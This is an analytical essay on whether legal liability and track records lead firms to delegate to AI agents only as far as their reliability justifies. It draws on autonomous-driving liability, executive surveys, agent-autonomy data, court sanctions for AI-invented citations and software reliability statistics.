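Carmakers sell similar technology under different divisions of responsibility, which allows a rough comparison. At Level 2 of the industry's scale, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away until it signals them to take over.

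Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States. WardsAuto describes Level 3 as technology where "the vehicle assumes legal responsibility" for driving under specific conditions. A vehicle cannot pay damages, so the manufacturer is the obvious defendant, but being the obvious defendant is a weaker commitment than promising to pay every claim. The US version worked only up to 40 mph, and only in California and Nevada. McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot at 62 mph, above that limit, on a road with intersections. Autopilot was also far more common. Tesla's US recall of December 2023, which added warnings for drivers, covered about two million cars.

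The optimistic argument would predict this pattern. A manufacturer allows the system to drive under narrower conditions when it expects to be held responsible for crashes than when the driver is responsible.

However, Consumer Reports notes that Mercedes has stopped offering Drive Pilot on its newest S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and that Stellantis shelved its own in 2025. BMW's head of development said demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Liability may have added to the costs, but these companies did not give it as their main reason.

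Several other differences weaken the comparison. Level 3 is a harder task because the car cannot rely on an attentive driver to catch its mistakes, so even a manufacturer with no fear of lawsuits would have to restrict it more. Regulation also limited its use, since the first international rules capped these systems at 60 km/h (37 mph) and American manufacturers need approval state by state. Buyers had to pay €6,000 to €7,000 for an option that was often unavailable on the road they were using. Tesla has also long been more willing than Mercedes to take risks.

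Looking at Mercedes alone removes the differences between companies. Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with an advanced Level 2 system, which returns responsibility to the driver, but it is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a driverless taxi. A company trying mainly to avoid liability would be unlikely to do that. Waymo has also expanded its driverless taxis, which have no driver to share the blame. The comparison is consistent with liability making manufacturers cautious, but it cannot show how much of their caution comes from liability.

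### Ways to restore a clear payer

Optimists can reply that better records and simpler rules would solve much of this problem. A good log would record which version of the model the agent used, the instructions it received, the documents it read, the payments it made and who turned off approvals. If the log showed that the agent had the correct specification and still ordered the weak part, the bystander would look first at the developer and the product maker. If it showed that the manufacturer had supplied an outdated specification, the bystander would look at the manufacturer instead.

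Firms may not want to keep such a log. Suppose the log costs $1 per invoice and raises the bookkeeping firm's chance of having to pay from one in ten to one in two. With the agent that fails once in 50,000 invoices, the firm's expected liability rises from $10 to $50 per invoice, so it would go back to using clerks. Society would avoid an expected loss of $1,000 per invoice. But the firm was making $10 per invoice without the log, so it has no financial reason to keep one unless a law, a client or an insurer requires it.

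Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. This would give firms a reason to keep good records, unless they are uninsured or do not expect a claim.

Logs can also omit relevant facts. In the Workday case, the company says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had handed over did not include applicants' ages. To test for age discrimination, somebody would have to collect or estimate those ages, and an employer may prefer not to hold that information. Detailed records of payments and job applications also create privacy risks and cost money to store.

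A less burdensome approach is to make missing records count against the company that should have them. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that it would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could treat a missing agent log the same way. But a careful firm may then lose a case because it accidentally deleted a file, and the rule helps only victims who know enough to sue.

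Strict liability addresses Matthias's gap more directly. A developer or deployer would have to pay even if nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and the victim would not have to identify a careless decision. The victim would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, which is the main problem for a rejected job applicant. If several companies were strictly liable, they would still argue about their shares. A firm might also give up worthwhile uses because it has to pay for accidents it could not have prevented at a reasonable cost, while others receive some of the benefits.

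The clearest rule would make one party pay for everything, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Tran identifies it as one of the principles behind international nuclear liability, where a plant's operator pays even if a supplier's component failed. Victims then know whom to sue, and insurers need to cover only one company for each accident.

It is hard to decide which party should be liable. If the law made the model developer pay for every failed invoice, the manufacturer would stay cautious only if the developer charged for each invoice according to its risk, and the developer usually knows much less than the manufacturer about what a payment is for. If the deployer paid instead, the developer would have less reason to improve its model. The liability caps in the developer's standard contracts already have this effect.

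Making the deployer pay seems to suit the invoice example better, because the manufacturer decides which payments to delegate. It would not suit a fault that only the developer could find, such as a tendency to misread one type of specification. In that case, the deployer could pay the victim first and then recover part of the money from the developer. This would bring back the dispute about who caused the error, but only between the two companies and after the victim had been paid. The deployer would need enough money or insurance to pay first.

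Tran suggests that a pooled fund could compensate victims when nobody can identify the responsible company. But if every firm paid the same contribution, the fund would give none of them a reason to delegate less. A contribution based on the number and value of delegated payments would be better, but a careful firm would still pay for some of its careless competitors' mistakes.

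## Whether people who do pay for errors hold back

Even if a court can trace an error and the firm that delegated has to pay for it, the optimistic argument still depends on premise 3, that the firm holds back where the expected loss exceeds the benefit. There is some evidence about how executives, programmers and lawyers behave when they face consequences for their mistakes.

### Executives who say they slowed down

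Trout and colleagues report that about 60% of business leaders have deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. The figure comes from *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), a World Economic Forum article by a managing director of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), but there it covers only chief executives. BCG surveyed 640 chief executives and about 1,700 other executives, mostly at companies with revenue above $500 million a year.

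BCG's published slides, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), omit this question, so it is unclear how much these executives slowed down, or for how long. The slides report that 94% of organisations would keep investing in AI even if it did not pay off in 2026. That is compatible with their slowing down, since a company can spend heavily on AI and still have a clerk approve every payment. BCG also classes about 70% of the chief executives as "pragmatists", who invest only where they see clear value and low risk, which is close to what premise 3 requires.

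But executives can easily claim to be careful when they are not. The survey also does not show whether the companies that slowed down were the ones with unreliable systems. A firm that delays a harmless scheduling tool and rushes out a payment agent could truthfully give the same answer as a firm that does the opposite.

### Programmers who approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines behaviour across millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but the user can let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten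 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic thinks experienced users now supervise by watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. If so, their trust is calibrated, meaning it matches what the agent can do. Programmers are a reasonable test of premise 3 because they usually have to repair the code that an agent breaks. Some evidence also suggests that trust followed performance. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

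Habit could produce much of the same pattern. Because the default setting requires approvals, some users may have got tired of clicking, or taken a while to find the option they wanted all along. The experienced users are also a different group. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and people disappointed by it had probably stopped using it.

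The rise in interruptions is not clear evidence of vigilance either. Users supplied corrections or missing technical context in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work, which needs more help.

Users approve 93% of the agent's requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article about the auto mode that Anthropic later added to Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would approve 99% of requests from an agent that was right 99% of the time. To detect carelessness, we would need to know how many of the approved requests were mistakes.

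A better test is whether people delegate less when mistakes are harder to undo. Anthropic also studied agents that companies built on its models. Of their actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions. This fits the break-even formula, which allows a high failure rate where the loss is small. It seems to me stronger evidence for the optimists than the approval rates are.

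However, Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it often overestimated human involvement. A person was involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and mistakes in a complex task do not necessarily cause serious harm. Still, one would not expect this pattern if people watched most closely where failure was most likely.

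Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. It contrasts the longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, and METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate. At that rate, delegation is worthwhile under the break-even formula only if the loss from a failure is less than twice the benefit. Users who kept the agent to shorter jobs may have been right to do so. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it gains when people use it more freely.

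Programming is a favourable case for premise 3 because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output takes much more effort in fields such as law.

### Lawyers who pay personally

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its accuracy, whoever or whatever drafted it. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation to a nonexistent case.

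Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026, two days after its last update. It counted 587 US decisions involving lawyers: four in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, 361 so far in 2026 and one undated. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 465, more than twice the 2025 figure. Another 885 US decisions involved people representing themselves. The worldwide total was 2,184. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives 2,203 for what is probably the same list slightly later, including 1,264 from 2026.

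Most of the financial penalties are modest. Vaquill found a sum above $1 in 158 of the 587 entries and a professional sanction in 116. The median of those sums was $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, $15,500 of this was a penalty, at $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, and the rest was the other side's legal fees. The judge also dismissed the claims permanently. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

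Suppose a lawyer would spend $600 worth of time checking the citations in a brief. If the only risk is a $3,000 fine, skipping the check saves money on average unless the chance of a fine is above 20%. With a $110,000 penalty, that threshold falls to about one in 180. A lawyer who might also lose clients or a licence has much more reason to check, but the typical fine on its own is a weak deterrent. An Alabama federal court said in 2025 that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers enough, and the Sixth Circuit wrote in 2026 that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate" before fining two lawyers $15,000 each.

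Small fines also make this an imperfect test of premise 3. The client may lose the case, and opponents and judges spend time looking for court decisions that do not exist. Unless the court shifts those costs to the lawyer, the lawyer does not pay for all the harm.

Many of the lawyers do not seem to have weighed the risk. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that many lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90% of the firms involved. If liability makes people careful, solo lawyers should be among the most careful, because they bear their own penalties. But they have heavy caseloads and nobody to check their work. Small practices also dominate the American profession, which may partly explain their share of the cases.

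Ignorance cannot explain every case. Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

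### Why the court data do not give an error rate

There were about 26 times as many decisions involving lawyers in roughly the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2024. This count cannot show whether lawyers have become more or less careful, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents they filed. The rate of detected errors roughly halved if they filed 50 times as many, but more than doubled if they filed ten times as many.

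Fake citations are probably also more likely to be caught now. Judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically. A fake citation that would have passed unnoticed in 2023 might lead to a written decision today. Charlotin also adds older decisions as they come to light, so the 2026 figure will probably rise even for months that have already passed.

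Researchers have begun work on the missing total. *The New Pro Se* (2026) sorts federal complaints from people without lawyers by whether they show signs of AI use. Among complaints not written on a standard form, the AI-flagged ones had a median citation density 37% higher than the others. More citations give AI more chances to invent one. A similar count of lawyers' filings would be more useful here.

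Scientific papers are easier to study because researchers can count all the references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that references to nonexistent publications have surged. But even the share of references that are fake can rise because more authors use AI, without any of them becoming less careful.

Better models have not clearly solved the problem of invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that these did not become consistently rarer across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1, now about a year old, produced them more often than the best version from mid-2024. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) also finds no consistent fall, while the number of court filings containing them keeps growing.

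Court data show that hundreds of American lawyers filed AI output without checking it properly, years after the first widely reported fine in June 2023. This refutes the strongest version of the optimistic conclusion, that people never delegate more to AI than its reliability justifies. The data are weak evidence about the typical lawyer, since the United States has more than a million lawyers.

### Fewer incidents per use, but more incidents

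In an appendix to their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues tried to estimate the rate of incidents relative to usage for AI as a whole, similar to road deaths per mile driven. They combined news reports of incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents. Their index of usage combined the number of users, messages and tokens (the units of text that models process) with companies' spending on AI models.

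Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose to 3.77 times their starting level, or by roughly 100% a year, while usage rose to 19.26 times its 2023 level, or by roughly 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%.

In the invoice example, these figures show that total harm can rise while delegation becomes more sensible. Suppose firms delegate one million invoices to an agent that fails once in a million. They gain $20 million but expect to lose $50 million, so delegation is unprofitable. If the failure rate then falls by 80% and the number of invoices grows to 19.26 million, they expect almost four failures, costing about $193 million. But they gain $385 million, so delegation is now profitable.

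This depends on each loss staying the same size. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, and contrast an invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. If the loss from a failed payment also grew fivefold, the expected loss would return to $50 per invoice, and the firms should go back to their clerks.

The authors call their result directional, not definitive. They have only three annual data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. Removing any one series leaves the ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, and the ratio still falls in 35 of the 36 combinations that leave out two series. But this only tests the choice of data sources, and the same failures could be missing from all of them. Companies have reason to hide their mistakes, so nobody knows how often AI fails inside them.

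The incident index also includes banned accounts and reports of child abuse material, which concern deliberate misuse rather than honest mistakes. Most usage is by consumers, so millions of new requests for recipes could lower the ratio even if payment agents failed as often as before. In the only comparison within one company, the ratio fell much less, by about 12%. OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages grew 5.8-fold. Better detection may account for some of the extra actions.

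### More capable, but not much more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability directly by testing 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer service and general research tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and introduced technical faults. Over those 24 months, the models became much more capable but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all in research tasks.

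The result is compatible with a falling number of incidents per use, because Rabanser and colleagues partly measure consistency, which is separate from how often an agent succeeds. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success, and average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest therefore scores 1, the maximum, while one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64.

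The manufacturer might still prefer the less capable agent. Once it knows which invoices that agent gets wrong, it can give them to clerks and delegate the rest safely. The other agent fails on a random tenth of attempts, so no type of invoice is safe to delegate to it. A manager who looks only at the average success rate would choose the wrong agent for unsupervised work.

Recent models did become more reliable in some respects. Their stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, and they broke fewer safety rules. But they did not get consistently better at telling which of their answers were wrong, so a firm cannot rely on the agent to send every doubtful invoice to a clerk. In customer service, incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

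The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, and stronger models have appeared since. But it identifies a way premise 3 can fail without recklessness. A firm may see its agent complete harder work, take this as proof of reliability, and remove the checks. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own.

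### Why a firm that pays may delegate anyway

The executive who decides to delegate may have left the firm by the time a failure occurs. Apotheker gives the median tenure of a chief executive as about five years. Suppose the manufacturer lets the one-in-a-million agent pay 100,000 invoices a year. Over five years, the manufacturer gains $10 million and expects to lose $25 million, so it should keep its clerks. But there is a 61% chance that no failure will occur in that time, and the chief executive can then leave with a record of savings.

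Fear of dismissal can make this worse. Half of the chief executives in BCG's survey believed their jobs depended on getting AI right. Suppose the manufacturer's chief executive sees a 30% chance of dismissal for falling behind on AI, and a 50% chance if the agent loses $50 million. The chance of at least one such failure in five years is 39%, so delegating carries only about a 20% risk of dismissal. Delegating is therefore safer for the executive even though it is worse for the firm. The owners could hold back part of the executive's pay until a failure has had time to occur, but if failures occur once a decade, the wait would be longer than most executives would accept.

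Boards, which represent the owners, may be the ones pressing for speed. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members. About 60% of the chief executives said their boards were rushing AI. Board members who were less sure of their own knowledge of AI were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly. Chief executives believed that 35% of their performance review depended on meeting targets for the return on AI, while board members put the figure at 27%. The chief executives may exaggerate the pressure because they are complaining about their bosses, but those who believe they are under pressure will act on that belief.

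The pressure varies by country. In the earlier BCG survey, 26% of British and 23% of American chief executives said they felt pressure to act on AI or risk falling behind, compared with 3% in India. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead*, which accompanies the slides, suggests that short-term pressure from stock markets may partly explain this. It also reports that confidence in AI's payoff falls from 62% among chief executives to 48% among non-technical executives below the top level, who may have a more realistic view of the daily work. If so, chief executives, who have the most power to delegate, may be among the least aware of what can go wrong.

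Competition affects lawyers as well. Lawyers who charge by the hour can bill clients for checking citations, but those who charge a fixed price do the checking at their own expense. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, the legal journalist Joe Patrice predicts that AI will push firms away from hourly billing, which may make them more tempted to accept a first draft.

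Competition can lead even a patient, well-informed firm to delegate too much. Suppose two manufacturers can each save $20 per invoice by delegating, at an expected loss of $50, which they pay in full. If only one delegates, its lower costs also let it take business worth $40 per invoice from the other. The first manufacturer's gain or loss per invoice is then:

| | Rival keeps its clerks | Rival delegates |
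|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer keeps its clerks** | $0 | −$40 |
| **Manufacturer delegates** | +$10 | −$30 |

The manufacturer is $10 better off delegating, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate and each loses $30 per invoice, although both would have been better off keeping their clerks. Making them pay for the whole harm does not prevent this, because the $50 already includes it. They would hold back only if a rule stopped both from delegating at once, or if something such as punitive damages or a tax made delegating cost each of them more than $10 extra per invoice.

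## What a short clean record can show about rare failures

Premise 2 of the optimistic argument is that whoever delegates can tell how reliable the system is. A firm's most obvious evidence is its own record. If a serious failure would cost $50 million, 10,000 invoices paid without one are far too few to show that an agent is reliable enough, though its manager will probably feel that it has proved itself.

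### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each invoice, whatever happened on the others. It then gets through n invoices without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution of

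(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use to put an upper limit on how common a suspected side effect could be when nobody in a trial has had it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, warns that seeing no cases does not prove a treatment harmless.

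Ten thousand clean invoices rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,300. The break-even rate is one in 2.5 million, so the manufacturer would need about 7.5 million clean invoices to show that its agent fails less often than that. At 100,000 invoices a year, this would take 75 years.

A much worse agent could produce the same short record. An agent that fails on one in 50,000 invoices causes an expected loss of $1,000 per invoice, 50 times what the firm saves. Yet it has an 82% chance of paying 10,000 invoices without a failure. If 1,000 firms each used it for 10,000 invoices, about 820 would save $200,000 each and see no failures.

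Firms can learn about smaller losses much faster:

| Worst loss from one failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean invoices needed | Time at 100,000 invoices a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 | about a day |
| $200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | under four months |
| $50 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 7.5 million | 75 years |

This supports part of the optimists' case. A firm that caps its agent's payments can soon find out whether the agent is reliable enough to make payments of that size. But the firm takes a risk if it treats success with small payments as proof that the agent can handle a whole payment run.

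The 95% test would also reject many good agents. An agent that fails once in five million invoices is worth using, but it has only a 22% chance of paying 7.5 million without a failure. To have a 75% chance of passing, an agent would need a failure rate about one-tenth of the break-even rate.

### What engineers learned from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for systems on which lives depend. Such software fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

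The two NASA researchers also examined a popular shortcut, in which developers fix each bug as it appears, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and use it to predict how reliable the program will become. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as developers removed the first few bugs. According to the curve, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

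Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example of the same diminishing returns. The developers of a command and control system increased total testing time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

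Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, after a clean run, an observer with no prior opinion should expect an even chance that the system will last as long again. On that basis, a manufacturer whose agent has handled 10,000 invoices without a failure would give it a 50% chance of getting through the next 10,000 and only a 9% chance of getting through the next 100,000. These estimates are too pessimistic for a firm with other good evidence about the agent, but the clean record alone does not justify much more confidence.

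*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

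Less serious accidents are easier to study because they are more common. About two months without an injury would be enough to show that the same fleet's injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers, and about one month without a crash would show the same for its crash rate. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, enough for those two tests but far too few to test the death rate.

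Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run very quickly. An invoice agent is such a system. The manufacturer pays an invoice about every five minutes, but if a simulated invoice takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies of the agent could process 7.5 million invoices in about 21 hours.

Someone would still have to check whether each payment was right. At $2 per payment, the test would cost $15 million, far more than one manufacturer saves in a year. A product maker with 1,000 customers could recover this by charging each of them $15,000, though it would have to repeat the test for each new model. It could use another program as the checker, but one built on the same model might make the same mistakes.

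Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test set-up can be trusted. Seven million simulated invoices would be little help if the simulation left out the unusual invoice that causes the failure.

### Using what the firm already knows

A firm usually knows something about an agent before the agent starts. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with the results of a test. It also suits the firm's decision better than the rule of three does. A firm that wants to maximise its average gain needs to know the expected failure rate, which determines the expected loss, but it doesn't need 95% confidence that the agent beats break-even.

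If the firm starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate after n clean uses is 1/(n + 2). This would reduce the number of clean invoices the manufacturer needs from 7.5 million to about 2.5 million, which is still 25 years' worth.

Good prior evidence shortens the test much more. Suppose the manufacturer starts out 90% sure that its agent fails no more than once in 25 million invoices, but has no idea how often it fails if that is wrong. Frequent failures would soon show up, and a failure rate only slightly worse than break-even would do little damage. The dangerous rates lie in between, where failures are rare enough to stay hidden for months but common enough to be ruinous. Even if the manufacturer assumes the most harmful of these rates, about 110,000 clean invoices, which take about 13 months, bring the expected loss below $20. If it starts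 out only 50% sure, it needs about 770,000, which take nearly eight years.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply similar reasoning, which they call conservative Bayesian inference, to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method considers all the more detailed beliefs that fit this statement and uses the one that leads to the most cautious conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that high enough prior confidence could reduce the test driving to a feasible distance.

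The firm therefore needs a sound reason for its initial 90%. For an AI model, the best reason may be a safeguard outside the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For example, the manufacturer's bank could refuse any payment above $10,000 to an account it has not paid before. Engineers can check that rule thoroughly without understanding why the model acts as it does.

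The developer's past record is weaker evidence. Eight successes in eight attempts give a 90% chance that the next will succeed, by the formula Littlewood and Strigini use for a development method. But a success here would be a model that fails less than once in 25 million invoices, and few models stay in use long enough for anyone to confirm that. The next model would also have to resemble the earlier ones in the ways that affect reliability, and nobody has a good measure of this.

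A firm may also mislead itself. The difference between 90% and 50% confidence amounts to more than six years of testing, so a manager eager to delegate has a strong incentive to choose 90%. The product maker probably has the best evidence, but it also wants to sell the product.

Littlewood and Strigini mention a more modest approach from the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. A manufacturer that adopted this rule for its agent would have to keep the worst possible loss below $200,000, the loss at which one failure in 10,000 is the break-even rate.

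### Why an AI record is weaker than the count suggests

All these calculations assume the manufacturer keeps using the same agent. Developers often replace their models within months. If the product maker adopts a new model every six months, each version pays at most about 50,000 of the manufacturer's invoices. Even a perfect record over that many invoices rules out only failure rates above about one in 17,000.

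The old record is still some evidence about the new model if the two are similar, but an update can introduce a fault. Suppose the old version was almost perfect, and there is a 5% chance that the new one has a fault that makes it fail once in every 50,000 invoices. The expected loss is then about $50 per invoice, so the firm should bring back its clerks. Delegation remains worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is below about 2%.

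*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes recent research that extends conservative Bayesian methods to software that changes. Evidence from before an update can support claims about the new version if the assessor has reason to think the update was an improvement. A small correction to the agent's instructions might meet that condition. It is harder to make that case for a newly trained model, because Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were much more capable but only slightly more reliable.

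The manufacturer could refuse updates and keep building its record on the old model, but it would miss improvements, and the developer might eventually withdraw that model anyway. Insurers have a similar problem, since Trout and colleagues expect data on past losses to go out of date quickly.

The agent's work changes too. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate from one setting to the next. If the manufacturer starts with regular suppliers and later adds foreign ones, its clean record comes mostly from the regular suppliers' easier invoices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to move from less critical to more critical work in this way. This order limits early losses, but the evidence always comes from easier work than the firm is about to delegate.

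Errors also tend to cluster. If the manufacturer's 20 suppliers each use a different invoice layout, and the agent always reads a given layout correctly or always misreads it, 10,000 invoices amount to only 20 independent tests. A perfect record would then rule out only faults that affect more than about one layout in seven. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study how to assess software when one result changes the chances of the next, which the rule of three does not account for.

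A record may look clean because errors went undetected. The manufacturer will notice that $50 million is missing, but it may not notice for years that the agent ordered a slightly weak part. If its audits catch only half of such errors, 10,000 orders with no detected errors provide about as much evidence that these errors are rare as 5,000 orders would if the audits caught every one.

An accurate count of failures can still mislead if the log doesn't record what kind they were. An agent that holds up a valid invoice causes an annoying phone call, but approving a false one may cause a disaster. Salako and Muhammad examine a similar distinction between false alarms and missed dangers in self-driving cars. They find that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that combine the two, even when they try to be cautious.

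### How people judge a clean record

A firm that did all these calculations would often refuse to delegate its largest payments, even to an agent reliable enough to handle them, so delegation would lag behind reliability. But most managers probably judge by experience, which can make a rare danger seem smaller than it is.

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) showed this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They had students choose between pairs of gambles. Some students read the exact outcomes and odds. Others could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to sample the outcomes, before making one choice that counted.

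One of the six problems resembles delegation. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling.

Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total. Someone who pressed the risky button seven times had a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. The students also gave more weight to what they had seen most recently.

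The manager with 10,000 clean invoices has a similar problem. If the agent fails once in 50,000 invoices, the manager is more likely than those students were to have seen no failures. The students could take more samples in a little time, whereas the manager would have to wait years.

The experiment is only a rough guide to how companies behave. It had about 25 students in each group for each problem, the stakes were small, and an event with a 10% chance is not very rare. A company also has lawyers and accountants who can describe a $50 million failure to a manager who has never seen one. But people who read about a rare danger often give it too much weight, and someone who has just experienced a failure may also overreact. Still, a manager who hears only that the agent has made no serious mistakes in 10,000 invoices is likely to be too confident. The manager should also hear that the agent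 could still be failing once in 3,300 invoices.

### Pooling the records of many firms

Firms can learn much faster by pooling their records. If 1,000 firms each delegate 10,000 tasks to the agent that fails once in 50,000, they should expect about 200 failures between them. More than 800 of the firms would still have clean records, but all of them would know from the pooled records that the agent was unsafe. If the group had no failures in its 10 million tasks, it could rule out any failure rate above about one in 3.3 million, which is below the break-even rate.

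A pool can also build up a record quickly enough to keep up with new models. If 1,000 manufacturers each paid 100,000 invoices a year, together they would pay 7.5 million in about four weeks.

The firms would not have to wait for all 200 failures, which would cost $10 billion. The first would come, on average, after 50,000 invoices, or 50 per firm. An agent at the break-even rate would have only a 2% chance of failing that early, so a single failure would be a strong reason to stop. But the firms would have to share the news quickly, because if they took a month, they could expect about 170 failures before anyone reacted.

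Pooling works only if the firms use the agent in similar ways. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* argues that records are comparable only when agents have the same defined role and limited permissions. We can learn little about an agent that can open new accounts from the record of one that can pay only existing suppliers. The firms' records may also all lack the same kind of case. If a bank introduces a new payment format, ten million invoices in the old format are poor evidence of how the agent will handle it.

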